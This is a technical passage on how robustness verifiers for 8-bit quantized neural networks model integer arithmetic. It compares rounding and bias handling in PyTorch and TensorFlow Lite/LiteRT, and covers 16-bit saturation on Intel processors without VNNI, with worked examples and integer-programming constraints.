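| 8 | 9 | 3 | 23 | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| 12 | 27 | 16 | 23 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| 16 | 24 | 22 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

In each of the twelve comparisons, at least as many images became vulnerable as became robust. For these networks, the apparent advantage of quantization at large radii therefore depends on the undecided images.

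The number of changes is also surprisingly high for 8-bit quantization, which normally alters a network's outputs only slightly. An image close to a decision boundary should therefore tend to be vulnerable in both versions. But if both sets of results cover the same 100 images, all eight images that were vulnerable in the quantized CNN1 at radius 4 had been robust in the original. At radius 8, EQV decided 97 images and found 33 of them vulnerable. The counts imply that 29 of the 97 had been vulnerable before quantization and that 10 were vulnerable in both versions, which is close to the overlap of 9.9 (33 × 29 / 97) expected if the two groups were unrelated.

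Testing the two versions on different images, or training the networks in each pair differently, would easily explain an overlap no greater than chance. The paper doesn't address either possibility. Until someone repeats the comparison, these counts are weak evidence about how rounding to 8 bits affects the result for a particular image.

### What PyTorch computes for the example neuron

EQV's constraints always round ties up, so the example neuron's 13.5 becomes 14. Adding the zero point after rounding instead of before therefore gives the same result, as 10.5 rounds to 11 and adding 3 gives 14.

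PyTorch rounds ties to the even neighbour, so the order of rounding and adding the zero point matters. Its general requantization routine, which Supermodel's *requantize_from_int Class* reproduces, multiplies the accumulator, rounds the product, adds the zero point and then clips the result. An FBGEMM test file, Debian's *requantization_test.cc*, defines the expected result in the same order. For ARM processors, PyTorch's *Enable float requantization for avgpool/gavgpool ops* describes this order for convolutional and linear layers and extends it to average pooling. In this order, 10.5 rounds to 10, and adding a zero point of 3 gives 13.

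The routines that quantize a network's inputs once differed in this respect. PyTorch's *Unify numerics between fakequant and quant/dequant* later changed both ordinary quantization and the training simulation to add the zero point after rounding.

The multiplier introduces another difference, because 0.004 has no exact representation in binary. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is slightly larger, and multiplying it by 2,625 in 32-bit arithmetic gives about 10.500001, which is no longer a tie and rounds to 11. But PyTorch computes the multiplier from the layer's scales in 32-bit floating point. The source code in *ReluFused Class*, which prepares a linear layer for FBGEMM, multiplies the input scale by the weight scale and divides the product by the output scale. Small errors in these steps make the multiplier 8,589,934 / 2³¹, which is slightly less than 0.004. If FBGEMM then multiplies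 in 32-bit floating point, as PyTorch's own code for AVX-512 processors does according to Supermodel, the result is about 10.499999, which rounds to 10.

| Calculation | Value before rounding | Output integer |
|---|---|---|
| EQV's constraints | 13.5 | 14 |
| Ties to even, zero point added before rounding | 13.5 | 14 |
| Ties to even, zero point added after rounding | 10.5 | 13 |
| As above, with 0.004 stored in 32 bits | 10.500001 | 14 |
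| As above, with PyTorch's computed multiplier | 10.499999 | 13 |

A property proved correctly for EQV's model can be false for the running network if their results differ by even one step. Suppose the example neuron produces the score for label 1, and the score for label 0 is always 13. EQV's model gives label 1 a score of 14, so it predicts label 1. In PyTorch both scores are 13, and an implementation that breaks ties in favour of the first label returns label 0.

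With these scales, one in every 250 accumulator values produces a tie. PyTorch's computed multiplier puts each positive tie slightly below the halfway point, so the two calculations give different results for every positive tie. These scales are unusually round, however. PyTorch normally derives scales from the range of values it observes, which makes exact ties rare. The 32-bit error can still move a value across a rounding threshold, but only if the value is within roughly a millionth of that threshold.

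Huang and colleagues measure speed and robustness in their experiments and don't report comparing EQV's integers with PyTorch's. Even a direct comparison could miss the tie rule. An older PyTorch test file requires FBGEMM's output to match a simple reference calculation exactly on random inputs, using scales of 1.5, 0.4 and 125.1234. With these scales, an exact tie would require a whole number that is an odd multiple of half the ratio 125.1234 / (1.5 × 0.4) = 208.539. The test can never produce one, because a multiple of half that ratio is a whole number only if the multiplier is even.

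A verifier could reproduce PyTorch's rounding exactly. For a fixed neuron, multiplying by a positive number and rounding never reverses the order of two accumulator values, even in floating point. The output is therefore a step function of the accumulator value, and the verifier could find exactly where each step begins by running PyTorch's own calculation. The integer program would then need a threshold for each possible output, much like QVIP's encoding, and would lose some of the simplicity that makes EQV fast.

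### Bias, activation range and the choice of kernel

EQV's formula adds the quantized bias after the multiplication, in units of the output's scale. PyTorch keeps the bias as a floating-point number and passes it to FBGEMM with s_x·s_w, the accumulator's scale. The code comments list the bias among the corrections to the integer product. The reference calculation in the older test file also adds the bias to the accumulator before rescaling.

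The two arrangements are equivalent in exact arithmetic if b_q may be a fraction. If b_q must be a whole number, as the word "quantized" suggests, they can differ. For the example neuron, a bias of 0.03 is 0.6 of an output step, or 150 on the accumulator's scale. The total is then 2,775, which rescales to 11.1 and gives an output of 11 + 3 = 14. Rounding the bias to one whole output step first gives a = 14.5, which EQV's constraints round up to 15.

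PyTorch stores 8-bit activations as unsigned integers, and its general requantization routine clips to the full range of that type, 0 to 255, as EQV does. But with FBGEMM's default settings, PyTorch chooses scales so that the values observed during calibration occupy only half of the range. A PyTorch developer explains in the forum thread *Is there anything wrong with the Quantization Math?* that this is because FBGEMM's linear routines can overflow. EQV's formula assumes that the accumulator always holds the true sum, so it does not describe a layer in which a partial sum overflows.

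A hand-written formula can give very different results from the kernel. In *Logits mismatch between PyTorch inference and manual implementation*, a thread on the same forum, a user quantized a small network without the reduced range and wrote out the layer calculation, with the bias on the accumulator's scale and the zero point added after rounding. Even after allowing for ReLU, ten of the first layer's 16 outputs differed from PyTorch's, one by 19 steps, which is too much for rounding to explain. Nobody in the thread identified the cause, and the person who replied said only that the implementations might differ.

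PyTorch also has more than one set of kernels. Its older documentation describes backends as kernels "usually with different numerics", and users can switch between FBGEMM and QNNPACK, a library designed for mobile processors. The developers promise that FBGEMM gives identical results on different machines, and the code stops with an error on a processor that FBGEMM does not support. This promise does not cover other backends. When the developers compared FBGEMM with the backend for an accelerator called NNPI, the results differed by at most one step. PyTorch's *fix quantization mechanism to match nnpi* gives the type of rounding as the most likely cause.

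TensorFlow Lite rescales with integer multipliers instead of floating-point ones, so a single formula cannot be bit-exact for both frameworks. EQV's experiments used only PyTorch.

### PyTorch's newer quantization tools

Huang and colleagues used the static quantization tools in PyTorch's main package, which are being replaced by torchao. PyTorch's developers recommend torchao's quantize_ function for users who quantized a model layer by layer, and the pt2e workflow for those who relied on automatic conversion of the whole network. They had planned to delete the old tools in version 2.10, or in the first later version where nothing blocked the removal, but the functions were still public in May 2026.

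EQV's formula covers only some of torchao's quantization schemes. Besides integer zero points, PyTorch now supports schemes with no zero point and schemes with a floating-point zero point. EQV can represent a scheme with no zero point by setting z to 0. A floating-point zero point can shift the value by a fractional number of steps before rounding, so a verifier would need a different layer formula.

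## Rounding in TensorFlow Lite, now LiteRT

PyTorch converts a layer's accumulator to 8 bits with a floating-point multiplication. Google wanted TensorFlow Lite to run on processors that have only integer arithmetic, so TensorFlow Lite instead multiplies by a 32-bit integer and applies a bit shift. The original version of this integer calculation rounds twice, while a later version rounds once. They sometimes produce different integers, so anyone proving something about a LiteRT network has to specify which version they are modelling.

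### An integer and a shift in place of the multiplier

Jacob and colleagues start from the same multiplier as EQV, M = s_w·s_x / s_y. In their experience it always lies between 0 and 1, so they write it as

M = 2^(−n) · M₀,  with 0.5 ≤ M₀ < 1

where n is a whole number that is at least 0. The software computes M₀ in advance and stores it as m, the integer nearest to 2³¹·M₀. Because M₀ is at least 0.5, m is at least 2³⁰, which gives at least 30 bits of relative accuracy. If M = 0.3, for example, then M₀ = 0.6, n = 1 and m = 1,288,490,189.

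A layer then needs only integer operations:

1. Multiply the 8-bit weights and inputs, and add the products in a 32-bit accumulator.
2. Correct the sum for the zero points and add the 32-bit bias.
3. Multiply by m, divide by 2³¹ and round.
4. Shift right by n places, rounding again.
5. Add the output's zero point and clip to the 8-bit range, or to a narrower range if the activation function requires it.

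The correction in step 2 saves work. LiteRT's weights have a zero point of 0, so the kernel can multiply the raw inputs by the weights, then subtract the input's zero point times the sum of the weights. For the example neuron in the previous section, the raw products sum to 15 × 60 + 25 × 85 = 3,025. Subtracting 10 × (15 + 25) = 400 leaves 2,625, the same accumulator as before. The two forms are exactly equal, so a verifier can use either.

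The ARM kernel that Jacob and colleagues describe also depends on restricting weights to the range −127 to 127, which excludes −128. The product of a weight and a signed 8-bit input is then always smaller than 2¹⁴ in magnitude, so the kernel can safely add two products in 16 bits before adding their sum to the 32-bit accumulator. Without the restriction, two products of −128 × −128 would add up to 32,768, one more than a signed 16-bit integer can hold. A verifier that assumes an exact accumulator is therefore correct for this kernel only because the weights are restricted.

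### Ties and double rounding

On ARM processors, a single instruction, SQRDMULH, carries out step 3. No instruction does exactly what step 4 requires. The closest, RSHL, rounds ties upward, so −12/8 = −1.5 becomes −1 instead of −2. Jacob and colleagues wanted ties rounded away from zero, so they added instructions around RSHL to correct its upward bias.

Ties are common in step 4 because step 3 produces a whole number. With n = 3, about one in eight of these numbers produces a tie.

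Rounding twice can also change the result when the exact product is not close to a tie. Suppose M = 0.3 and the accumulator is 11. Step 3 computes 11 × 0.6 = 6.6 and rounds it to 7. Step 4 halves that to 3.5 and rounds it to 4. The exact product is 3.3, so rounding once would give 3.

For a positive accumulator A, single rounding moves the output from k to k + 1 when M·A reaches k + 0.5. Double rounding does so earlier, at k + 0.5 − 2^(−n−1). Negative values mirror this, except at exact ties. If the values of M·A are spread evenly, the two methods therefore disagree on a fraction 2^(−n−1) of them, which is a quarter when n = 1 and 1 in 256 when n = 7. When n = 0 there is no second rounding, so the results agree.

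The example neuron's multiplier of 0.004 equals 0.512 / 2⁷, so n = 7. In a layer of 1,000 such neurons, about four outputs would differ by one step.

### The change to a single rounding

In February 2021, an Arm engineer removed the second rounding from ruy, the matrix multiplication library that TensorFlow Lite used by default on ARM processors. Pinitas (2021), in *Simplify quantized multiplier*, explained that double rounding seemed unnecessary and that treating positive and negative ties symmetrically made implementations more complex. The new function, in a source file by Google (2020), adds half a unit and shifts once:

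y = (m·A + 2^(30+n)) >> (31 + n)

An ARM processor can still compute this with two instructions. The first, SQDMULH, discards the fraction instead of rounding, and the second is a rounding shift. For an accumulator of 11, the first turns 6.6 into 6 and the second halves it to 3. A comment in the source file gives an identity showing that the pair is equivalent to a single rounding when n is at least 1.

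The new function rounds ties upward, which Jacob and colleagues had worked to avoid. This matters much less here because exact ties are very rare. If m is odd and n is at least 1, a tie requires an accumulator with a magnitude of at least 2³¹, which no realistic layer produces. But ties are still common when the multiplier is a power of two.

Before the change, ruy had a third variant, which rounded twice but rounded ties upward in the second step. With M = 0.3, two accumulator values are enough to distinguish all three variants.

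| Rule | Accumulator 11 | Accumulator −11 |
|---|---|---|
| Two roundings, second sends ties away from zero | 4 | −4 |
| Two roundings, second sends ties upward | 4 | −3 |
| One rounding | 3 | −3 |

Rounding once is more accurate for a given multiplier, but the multiplier contains errors. The example neuron has scales of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. If the software stores them as 32-bit floating-point numbers and computes the multiplier from them in 64 bits, M is about 0.00399999976. Multiplying the accumulator of 2,625 by M gives 10.4999994 instead of 10.5. Single rounding gives 10, and adding the zero point of 3 gives 13. With double rounding, the first step computes 1,343.99992 and rounds it to 1,344, which removes the error. Dividing by 128 gives exactly 10.5, which rounds to 11, and the output is 14.

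For this neuron, double rounding therefore agrees with EQV's constraints, while single rounding agrees with PyTorch's result.

### Which kernels use which rule

TensorFlow's source code contains both single and double rounding. The compile-time setting TFLITE_SINGLE_ROUNDING selects one, and the code rounds twice if the setting is undefined. The setting also changes how TensorFlow rounds in bilinear image resizing. A model file stores scales and zero points but not this choice, so the same file can define different functions in two builds of the library.

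The choice between single and double rounding may vary even within one build. In the forum thread *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, a developer describes testing the reference kernels, the plain versions that other implementations imitate, for seven operations in TensorFlow 2.21.0. For each operation, a script searched for inputs on which the two rounding methods should give different results, then checked which result the kernel gave.

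| Operation | Script's verdict |
|---|---|
| Multiplication, addition, subtraction | Double |
| Depthwise convolution | Double |
| Ordinary convolution | Single |
| Fully connected layer | Single |
| Mean | Single |

The "single" verdicts may be wrong because the script contains an error. In step 3, TensorFlow's C++ code subtracts almost half from a negative number, divides, and rounds towards zero. The script uses Python's integer division, which rounds down. With M = 0.3 and an accumulator of −10, the C++ code correctly gets −6 from step 3 and −3 as the final result, while the script gets −7 and −4. Single rounding also gives −3, so the script would label a kernel "single" even though it rounds twice.

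The "double" verdicts are more reliable, because the kernel returned a number there that single rounding would not produce. The results are therefore consistent with a build that always rounds twice. Correcting the division and rerunning the script would show whether the build really mixes single and double rounding.

The evidence is firmer that the rule depends on the number of bits. For 64-bit accumulators, which layers with 16-bit activations use, TensorFlow has a separate function that first reduces m to 16 bits and then rounds the product once. Alfven (2023) notes in *Fix output diff caused by wrong rounding in Conv2d* that the reference code rounds 8-bit and 16-bit convolutions differently. The fix was to Arm's compiler for TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, the edition for very small processors. The compiler sometimes replaces a convolution with a fully connected layer, and its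 output was wrong until it kept the convolution's rounding rule after the replacement. A verifier that simplifies a network in the same way could make the same mistake.

The two editions of TensorFlow Lite can also differ. Arm's *CMSIS NN*, a library of fast kernels for small processors, is meant to be bit-exact with the TensorFlow Lite reference kernels. Its developers note that in some cases these kernels don't match the microcontroller edition's reference kernels, and that the library then follows the microcontroller edition. In the GitHub issue *Running the same model in TF and TFLiteMicro produces different outputs*, a user reports getting different outputs from the same model file in the two editions on the same computer. The user traced the difference to the fully connected kernel and thought it was too large to be explained by rounding.

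### What the LiteRT specification leaves open

Google wrote the LiteRT specification for hardware developers and offers only "some guarantees" to those who follow it. It expects small deviations to be acceptable in most cases and promises a set of tests with a tolerance for each operation, based on several models. But it says the nature of machine learning makes hard guarantees impossible. A device can therefore pass the tests and still differ from the reference kernels by one quantization step in some outputs.

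The specification fixes the number types and some of the scales for each operation, but not how to round during requantization. Softmax outputs, for example, always have a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128. Concatenation, reshaping and max-pooling must have the same scale and zero point for their inputs and outputs, so they need no requantization or rounding.

Addition is more complicated because each input and the output can have its own scale. The forum script reproduces LiteRT's method, which shifts both inputs left by 20 bits for extra precision, converts each to a common scale, adds them, and converts the sum to the output's scale. A verifier therefore has to apply the rounding rule three times for a single addition. If it rounds only at the end, it analyses a slightly different operation.

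Google had practical reasons for not choosing one rule. In a ruy source file (copyright Google, 2019), the developers explain that in early 2021 they still did not know whether any version of the code should serve as the standard. The library's routines for ARM and x86 processors happened to match the reference exactly, but some could have been faster without that match. Special-purpose accelerators vary more. Some multiply in 32-bit floating point, others in one of two 16-bit floating-point formats, and others in 16-bit fixed point. The developers saw no hope of a rule that would be efficient on all of them.

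Chong (2025), in *Add support for EXT-DOUBLEROUND and EXT-INEXACTROUND*, proposed adding a rounding mode to the rescaling operation in TOSA, a standard set of operations for neural network compilers. The mode can be single, double or inexact. If it is single or double, a verifier could read the intended rule from the compiled network instead of guessing it.

### Keeping both roundings in hardware

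*ZTA-Q* (Li, Kumar M and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a chip leaves these rounding steps out. It describes an accelerator for TensorFlow Lite networks, built on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The accelerator rounds once after multiplying and again after shifting, as in the original scheme, but stores each multiplier in 16 bits instead of 32.

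They compared three versions of the circuit on MobileNetV2, an image classifier, using 1,000 images from ImageNet. The first two versions discard fractions instead of rounding. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label has one of the network's five highest scores.

| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite | 72.0% | 91.6% |
| No rounding, one shift for all channels | 67.3% | 89.2% |
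| No rounding, a separate shift for each channel | 67.0% | 89.3% |
| Both roundings, a separate shift for each channel | 71.0% | 91.1% |

Restoring the two roundings recovered four of the five percentage points. Li and colleagues also removed each rounding separately and measured how far the layers' outputs moved from TensorFlow Lite's. Removing the rounding after the shift moved them almost as far as removing both, while removing the one after the multiplication had a much smaller effect. The arithmetic explains both results. If the shift doesn't round, results lose about half an output step on average. Discarding the fraction in the first step and rounding in the second is close to ruy's method of rounding once. The study therefore shows that the final rounding is important, but not that accuracy depends on rounding twice.

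On the full ImageNet validation set, the final design's accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of TensorFlow Lite's for every network tested. For MobileNetV2 with signed 8-bit integers, the design scored 70.68% and TensorFlow Lite scored 70.72%. For ResNet-50, a larger classifier, the scores were 74.36% and 74.58% respectively.

The design uses 26.3% more logic cells, 12.6% more registers and 150% more multiplier blocks than the original accelerator. Most of this increase does not come from rounding. The extra multiplier blocks come mainly from a wider multiplier, which the two versions without rounding also have. Adding both roundings to the second of those versions increases logic cells by about 11% and registers by about 3%, with no change in speed.

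The accelerator's high accuracy does not show that it is bit-exact. It stores a multiplier of 0.6 as 19,661 / 32,768, or about 0.600006, and this difference can move a value across a rounding threshold if the value is already very close to it. Two networks can also misclassify different images and still have the same accuracy, as long as they misclassify the same number.

The paper's formula for the first rounding adds an offset of 1 − 2¹⁴ to a negative product and then shifts right by 15 places. This gives the correct result only if the shift rounds towards zero. An ordinary arithmetic shift rounds down and would turn an exact −6 into −7. Anyone verifying the design would have to check the circuit to find out how its shift rounds.

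### Constraints for each rule

Both of LiteRT's rules are easy to write as exact integer constraints. Let A be the accumulator, including the bias, and y the rescaled result before the layer adds the output's zero point. For single rounding, one pair of inequalities is enough:

2^(31+n)·y ≤ m·A + 2^(30+n) ≤ 2^(31+n)·y + 2^(31+n) − 1

Every quantity is an integer, so the program can write a < b as a ≤ b − 1 and does not need the small constant ε that EQV uses.

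Double rounding needs an integer variable h for the intermediate result and, when n is at least 1, a binary variable b that is 1 when h is negative:

2³¹·h ≤ m·A + 2³⁰ ≤ 2³¹·h + 2³¹ − 1

2^n·y ≤ h + 2^(n−1) − b ≤ 2^n·y + 2^n − 1

−H·b ≤ h ≤ H·(1 − b) − b

H is an upper bound on |h|. With M = 0.3 and A = −11, the first line gives h = −7, the third sets b to 1, and the second becomes 2y ≤ −7 ≤ 2y + 1, so y = −4. Deleting b gives ruy's older variant, in which y = −3 for the same inputs. If a ReLU follows, the verifier can leave b out anyway, because when h is negative both tie rules give a result of 0 or less, which the ReLU replaces with the zero point.

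These constraints are mathematically exact, but their numbers are too large for a floating-point solver. With n = 7, a difference of 1 in the first pair of inequalities corresponds to about 4 × 10⁻¹² of an output step, far below the smallest tolerance Gurobi allows. A bit-vector solver avoids the problem because it handles 64-bit multiplications and shifts exactly.

An integer program can instead use thresholds on the accumulator, as it could for PyTorch's rounding. Let T_k be the smallest accumulator for which the kernel's own arithmetic produces at least k. With M = 0.3, the thresholds for outputs 1 to 4 are 2, 5, 9 and 12 under single rounding, and 1, 5, 8 and 11 under double rounding. A binary variable u_k then records whether the accumulator has reached each threshold:

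T_k − G·(1 − u_k) ≤ A ≤ T_k − 1 + G·u_k

Here G is a large constant, and after a ReLU, y is the sum of the u_k. The gap between the two cases is now a whole accumulator unit, and only the list of thresholds depends on the rounding rule. As with QVIP's encoding, the drawback is the number of binary variables, here up to 255 per neuron before interval bounds remove some.

A proof of robustness under one rounding rule does not establish robustness under the other, and neither rule is the safer one to assume. Suppose the score for label 1 comes from a neuron with M = 0.3 whose accumulator is 11 for every permitted input, and label 0 always scores 3. Double rounding gives label 1 a score of 4, so the network answers 1. Single rounding gives it a score of 3, which ties with label 0, so software that breaks ties in favour of the first label answers 0. The network is therefore robust only under double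 rounding if the correct label is 1, and only under single rounding if it is 0.

When the rule is unknown, a verifier can allow every result that any of the three variants could give:

y − 0.5 − 2^(−n−1) ≤ M·A ≤ y + 0.5 + 2^(−n−1)

In this formula, M is the stored multiplier, m / 2^(31+n). For an accumulator of 11 and M = 0.3, the formula permits both 3 and 4. A "safe" verdict would hold for all three kernels, but the method is no longer complete, because the solver may combine results in a way that no single kernel would. Small values of n make this worse by widening the permitted range. The formula also does not cover accelerators that multiply in 16-bit floating point, whose errors can be much larger.

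## Saturating 8-bit multiplication on Intel processors

Different rounding rules usually change a layer's output by one quantization step. On many Intel processors, a much larger error can occur before requantization, when the layer accumulates its products. These processors add products of 8-bit numbers in pairs and saturate any sum that does not fit in 16 bits. Newer Intel processors compute the exact sum, so the same model file can define different functions on different machines.

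### Three instructions or one

The cause, according to Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations*, is a fast instruction that multiplies unsigned 8-bit numbers by signed ones. The page belongs to the manual for oneDNN, a library of neural network routines that PyTorch can call. Layer inputs take the unsigned side, from 0 to 255, and weights the signed side, from −128 to 127. On processors with AVX2 or AVX-512, two sets of instructions that process many numbers at once, oneDNN uses three steps:

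1. VPMADDUBSW multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products in pairs. Each sum is a signed 16-bit integer, which saturates at −32,768 and 32,767.
2. VPMADDWD adds neighbouring 16-bit sums to give 32-bit integers.
3. VPADDD adds these to the accumulator.

Only the first step can saturate. In Intel's example, the processor multiplies each of two inputs of 255 by a weight of 127 and adds the products. The sum should be 255 × 127 + 255 × 127 = 64,770, but the processor returns 32,767. With weights of −128 instead, the sum should be −65,280, but the processor returns −32,768.

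oneDNN could avoid this by widening every number to 16 bits before multiplying, but that would halve the speed. Its developers instead expect users to choose ranges that cannot saturate.

Intel later added an instruction, VPDPBUSD, that adds four products directly to the 32-bit accumulator. Intel calls the feature DL Boost, and programmers usually call it VNNI, for vector neural network instructions. Slides from Intel (2018) show that 64 multiplications and additions take one instruction instead of three. Intel's Cascade Lake Xeons have VNNI, but the earlier Skylake generation does not.

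Suppose a neuron has the inputs and weights in Intel's example, no bias, zero points of 0 and a multiplier of 0.003. Its output is 194 with VNNI and 98 without it. If this neuron produces the score for label 1 and label 0 always scores 150, processors with and without VNNI give different labels.

Processors without VNNI are still in use. *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026) reports timings for an 8-bit network on a processor with AVX2 but not VNNI. The network took 26.56 milliseconds per inference on that processor and 20.75 on one with VNNI, although the floating-point version ran at almost the same speed on both.

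Whether saturation occurs depends on the library as well as the processor. Intel says that oneDNN does not saturate on processors too old for AVX2, but the developers of ONNX Runtime and OpenVINO say that the older SSE instructions can also saturate.

### Signed inputs

Many networks have signed inputs, for which these processors have no equally fast instruction. oneDNN therefore adds 128 to each input to make it unsigned, then subtracts 128 times the sum of the weights at the end. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel. With saturation they may not, as Intel shows with two inputs of 127 and two weights of 127:

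1. Adding 128 turns both inputs into 255.
2. The pair's sum of 64,770 saturates at 32,767.
3. Subtracting 128 × (127 + 127) = 32,512 leaves 255.

The correct answer is 127 × 127 + 127 × 127 = 32,258.

Even small inputs can cause saturation here, because an input of 0 becomes 128. With two weights of 127, the pair saturates once the original inputs add up to 3. Inputs of 2 and 1, for example, give 255 instead of 381. This pair can never contribute more than 255 to the accumulator, however large the inputs are.

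LiteRT's accumulator is exact, so a verifier could correct for the zero point before or after multiplying. But to model saturation, a verifier has to use the unsigned integers that the processor multiplies and make every correction afterwards.

### Why the pairing matters

Exact integer sums do not depend on the order of the additions. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tested this on two Raspberry Pi computers whose ARM processors use different multiplication instructions. They ran two image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, in TensorFlow Lite on 500 images, and every output matched bit for bit. For 50 of the images, they also compared all intermediate results, including the 32-bit accumulators, and found no differences.

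They also prove that the two ARM routines agree for sums of up to 131,072 products, far more than either network needs. The proof assumes that no product exceeds 127 × 128 in magnitude. This would be false if an input and a weight could both be −128, but the library they used excludes −128 as a weight.

Saturating sums depend on which products the processor pairs. For example, four inputs of 255 with weights 127, 127, −127 and 0 give the products 32,385, 32,385, −32,385 and 0.

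| Pairing | One pair's sum | Other pair's sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with second, third with fourth | 32,767 (should be 64,770) | −32,385 | 382 |
| First with third, second with fourth | 0 | 32,385 | 32,385 |

The second total is correct. Verification therefore requires knowing how the kernel arranges inputs and weights in memory, which a model file does not record. Rearranging sums into a tree, which made Giacobbe and colleagues' formulas solvable, is still valid after the 16-bit step, but the lowest level of the tree must add the same pairs as the kernel.

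Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra argue that different pairings explain why 8-bit networks give different results on different x86 processors. The arithmetic makes this possible, but they ran experiments only on ARM, and the x86 study they set out to explain used floating-point networks. How often the pairing changes a real network's output is therefore unknown.

For speed, one kind of FBGEMM routine keeps the running total in 16 bits, as well as the pair sums, so every addition to that total can also saturate. *FBGEMM* (2021) describes how the library counters this by moving the few large weights into a separate sparse matrix and using 16-bit accumulation only for the small ones. An exact model of this routine would need to include the order of all the additions and how the library splits the weights.

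### A test that needs only the weights

If every weight lies between −64 and 63, no pair can saturate. The inputs are at most 255, so a pair's sum is at most 255 × 64 × 2 = 32,640 in magnitude, which fits in 16 bits. Signed inputs also lie between 0 and 255 after the shift, so the same bound applies. Because the bound holds for every input and every pairing, a verifier can check the weights once, before any query.

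The same calculation shows which other ranges are safe.

| Inputs as the processor sees them | Weights | Largest pair sum | Smallest pair sum | Can saturate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | −128 to 127 | 64,770 | −65,280 | Yes |
| 0 to 255 | −64 to 63 | 32,130 | −32,640 | No |
| 0 to 127 | −128 to 127 | 32,258 | −32,512 | No |
| 64 to 191 | −128 to 127 | 48,514 | −48,896 | Yes |

The last row shows a mistake that Intel warns against, which is limiting signed inputs to the range from −64 to 63 instead of limiting the weights. The result can still saturate, because the shift turns that range into 64 to 191.

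A network can fail the weight test and still never saturate. When we know which weights are paired, we can use a more precise test. A pair is safe for all inputs exactly when its positive weights add up to at most 128 and its negative weights to at least −128. Weights of 100 and 28 pass, but 100 and 29 fail because 255 × 129 = 32,895, which exceeds the signed 16-bit maximum of 32,767. A pair with one positive and one negative weight always passes.

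*A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) applies a similar idea to a whole neuron. It limits the total magnitude of the neuron's weights during training so that even an accumulator with few bits can never overflow.

### What the frameworks do by default

Frameworks handle saturation in different ways, some of which change the network's function. When inputs and weights are both signed, oneDNN's convolution routine halves the weights on processors without VNNI and doubles the result afterwards. An odd weight such as 25 is rounded to 12 or 13 when halved, which is equivalent to using 24 or 26. The convolution no longer saturates, but it still differs from the one that runs with VNNI. oneDNN's fully connected layers have no such protection. According to oneDNN's newer *Quantization* page, intermediate results use wider integers, but 8-bit results may still vary slightly between processors.

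Unlike its newer tools, PyTorch's older tools protect against saturation by default. In version 2.7, PyTorch's *Source code for torch.ao.quantization.qconfig* sets a reduced range for the activations, not the weights, when the target is "x86". This target is still the default in PyTorch's *get_default_qconfig_mapping*. The "onednn" target uses the full range and prints a warning if the processor lacks VNNI.

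The reduced range puts calibrated values between 0 and 127, but it does not always prevent saturation. Requantization still clips at 255, so an input that drives a neuron beyond its calibrated range can produce an activation above 127, and the next layer may saturate. Calibration data cannot rule this out for every input within a robustness radius, so a verifier has to prove that the activations stay at or below 127 or check the pairs for saturation directly.

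Fang, Xia and colleagues (2026) state in *PyTorch 2 Export Quantization with X86 Backend through Inductor* that torchao's newer export workflow uses 8 bits for both activations and weights by default. Without VNNI, oneDNN "silently chooses" kernels that assume one of the two has only 7 bits, so saturation is possible.

torchao's developers also debated the default for its 8-bit tensors, which Cui (2026), in *Add reduce_range to avoid overflow in int8 tensor*, extended with an optional range of −64 to 63. One proposal was to choose the range automatically from the processor. A reviewer objected that this would be "a footgun" and that users should specify the numerics themselves. The version merged in April 2026 leaves the option off and offers a helper function that recommends a setting. This makes the stored integers predictable, but a network with the full range can still compute something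 different on an older processor.

ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running networks from many frameworks, uses signed activations and signed weights by default. Its guide *Quantize ONNX Models* associates saturation with unsigned activations and signed weights, and says that it generally has little effect on the final result. If accuracy drops sharply, the guide suggests 7-bit weights or unsigned weights. Networks with a separate scale for each channel generally need the 7-bit range on AVX2 and AVX-512 machines, probably because separate scales stretch each channel's weights across the full range, which creates more large integers.

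Unsigned weights have an advantage over 7-bit weights for verification, because adding 128 to every weight and to its zero point leaves the real values unchanged, whereas a 7-bit range makes the weights coarser and so changes the network. ONNX Runtime automates the conversion to unsigned weights with an option called *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix*, which was off by default when it was introduced. With the option on, if the processor lacks VNNI, the software checks whether any constant weight lies outside −64 to 63, and if so makes the weights unsigned.

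ONNX Runtime's developers later added a debugging tool after some models lost accuracy on AVX2 processors. *Add CMake option to enable saturation checker for ConvSymKernelAvx2* explains that the tool repeats each pair's calculation with 32-bit integers and logs a warning if the result would not fit in 16 bits. The checker covers one convolution routine and only the inputs someone runs, and developers have to enable it when they build the software.

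OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running networks, lists three settings for weight ranges in its *nncf*. The first halves the range in all convolutions and matrix multiplications, the second does so only in the first convolutions after each input, and the third leaves every range at 8 bits. For AVX2 and AVX-512 machines, the developers recommend the second setting because the first may reduce accuracy. The older tool that *nncf* replaced also used the second setting by default. Later layers can still saturate under this setting, so a proof has to check them separately.

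The weights alone can rule out saturation, although documentation for the older tool, OpenVINO's *[Deprecated] Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, says it is impossible to predict because the calculations run in parallel. According to the documentation, the only way to detect saturation is to compare accuracy on two processors and look for a difference of more than 1%. This is a poor test for verification, since equal accuracy does not imply equal outputs.

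### Adding saturation to a verifier

None of the verifiers described so far models 16-bit saturation. The five exact encodings, from Giacobbe and colleagues' to EQV, all treat the accumulator as an exact sum and clip only the neuron's output. This omission doesn't affect the verdict for a network that passes the weight test, but if a network fails the test, a "safe" verdict may be false on a processor without VNNI, even if the verifier models rounding perfectly.

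An exact model needs one extra variable p for each pair that could saturate. With inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂,

p = min(32,767, max(−32,768, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

The accumulator is the sum of the p values, plus the corrections for zero points and the bias. A layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons has 392 pairs per neuron, or 39,200 in total, while EQV clips only the layer's 100 outputs.

A pair can saturate only if both weights have the same sign, so it can reach only one of the two limits. For positive weights, p = min(32,767, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which needs one binary variable and the same kind of large constant that EQV uses for clipping. In the worst case, the layer needs 39,200 binary variables for saturation, compared with the 400 that EQV uses for its outputs.

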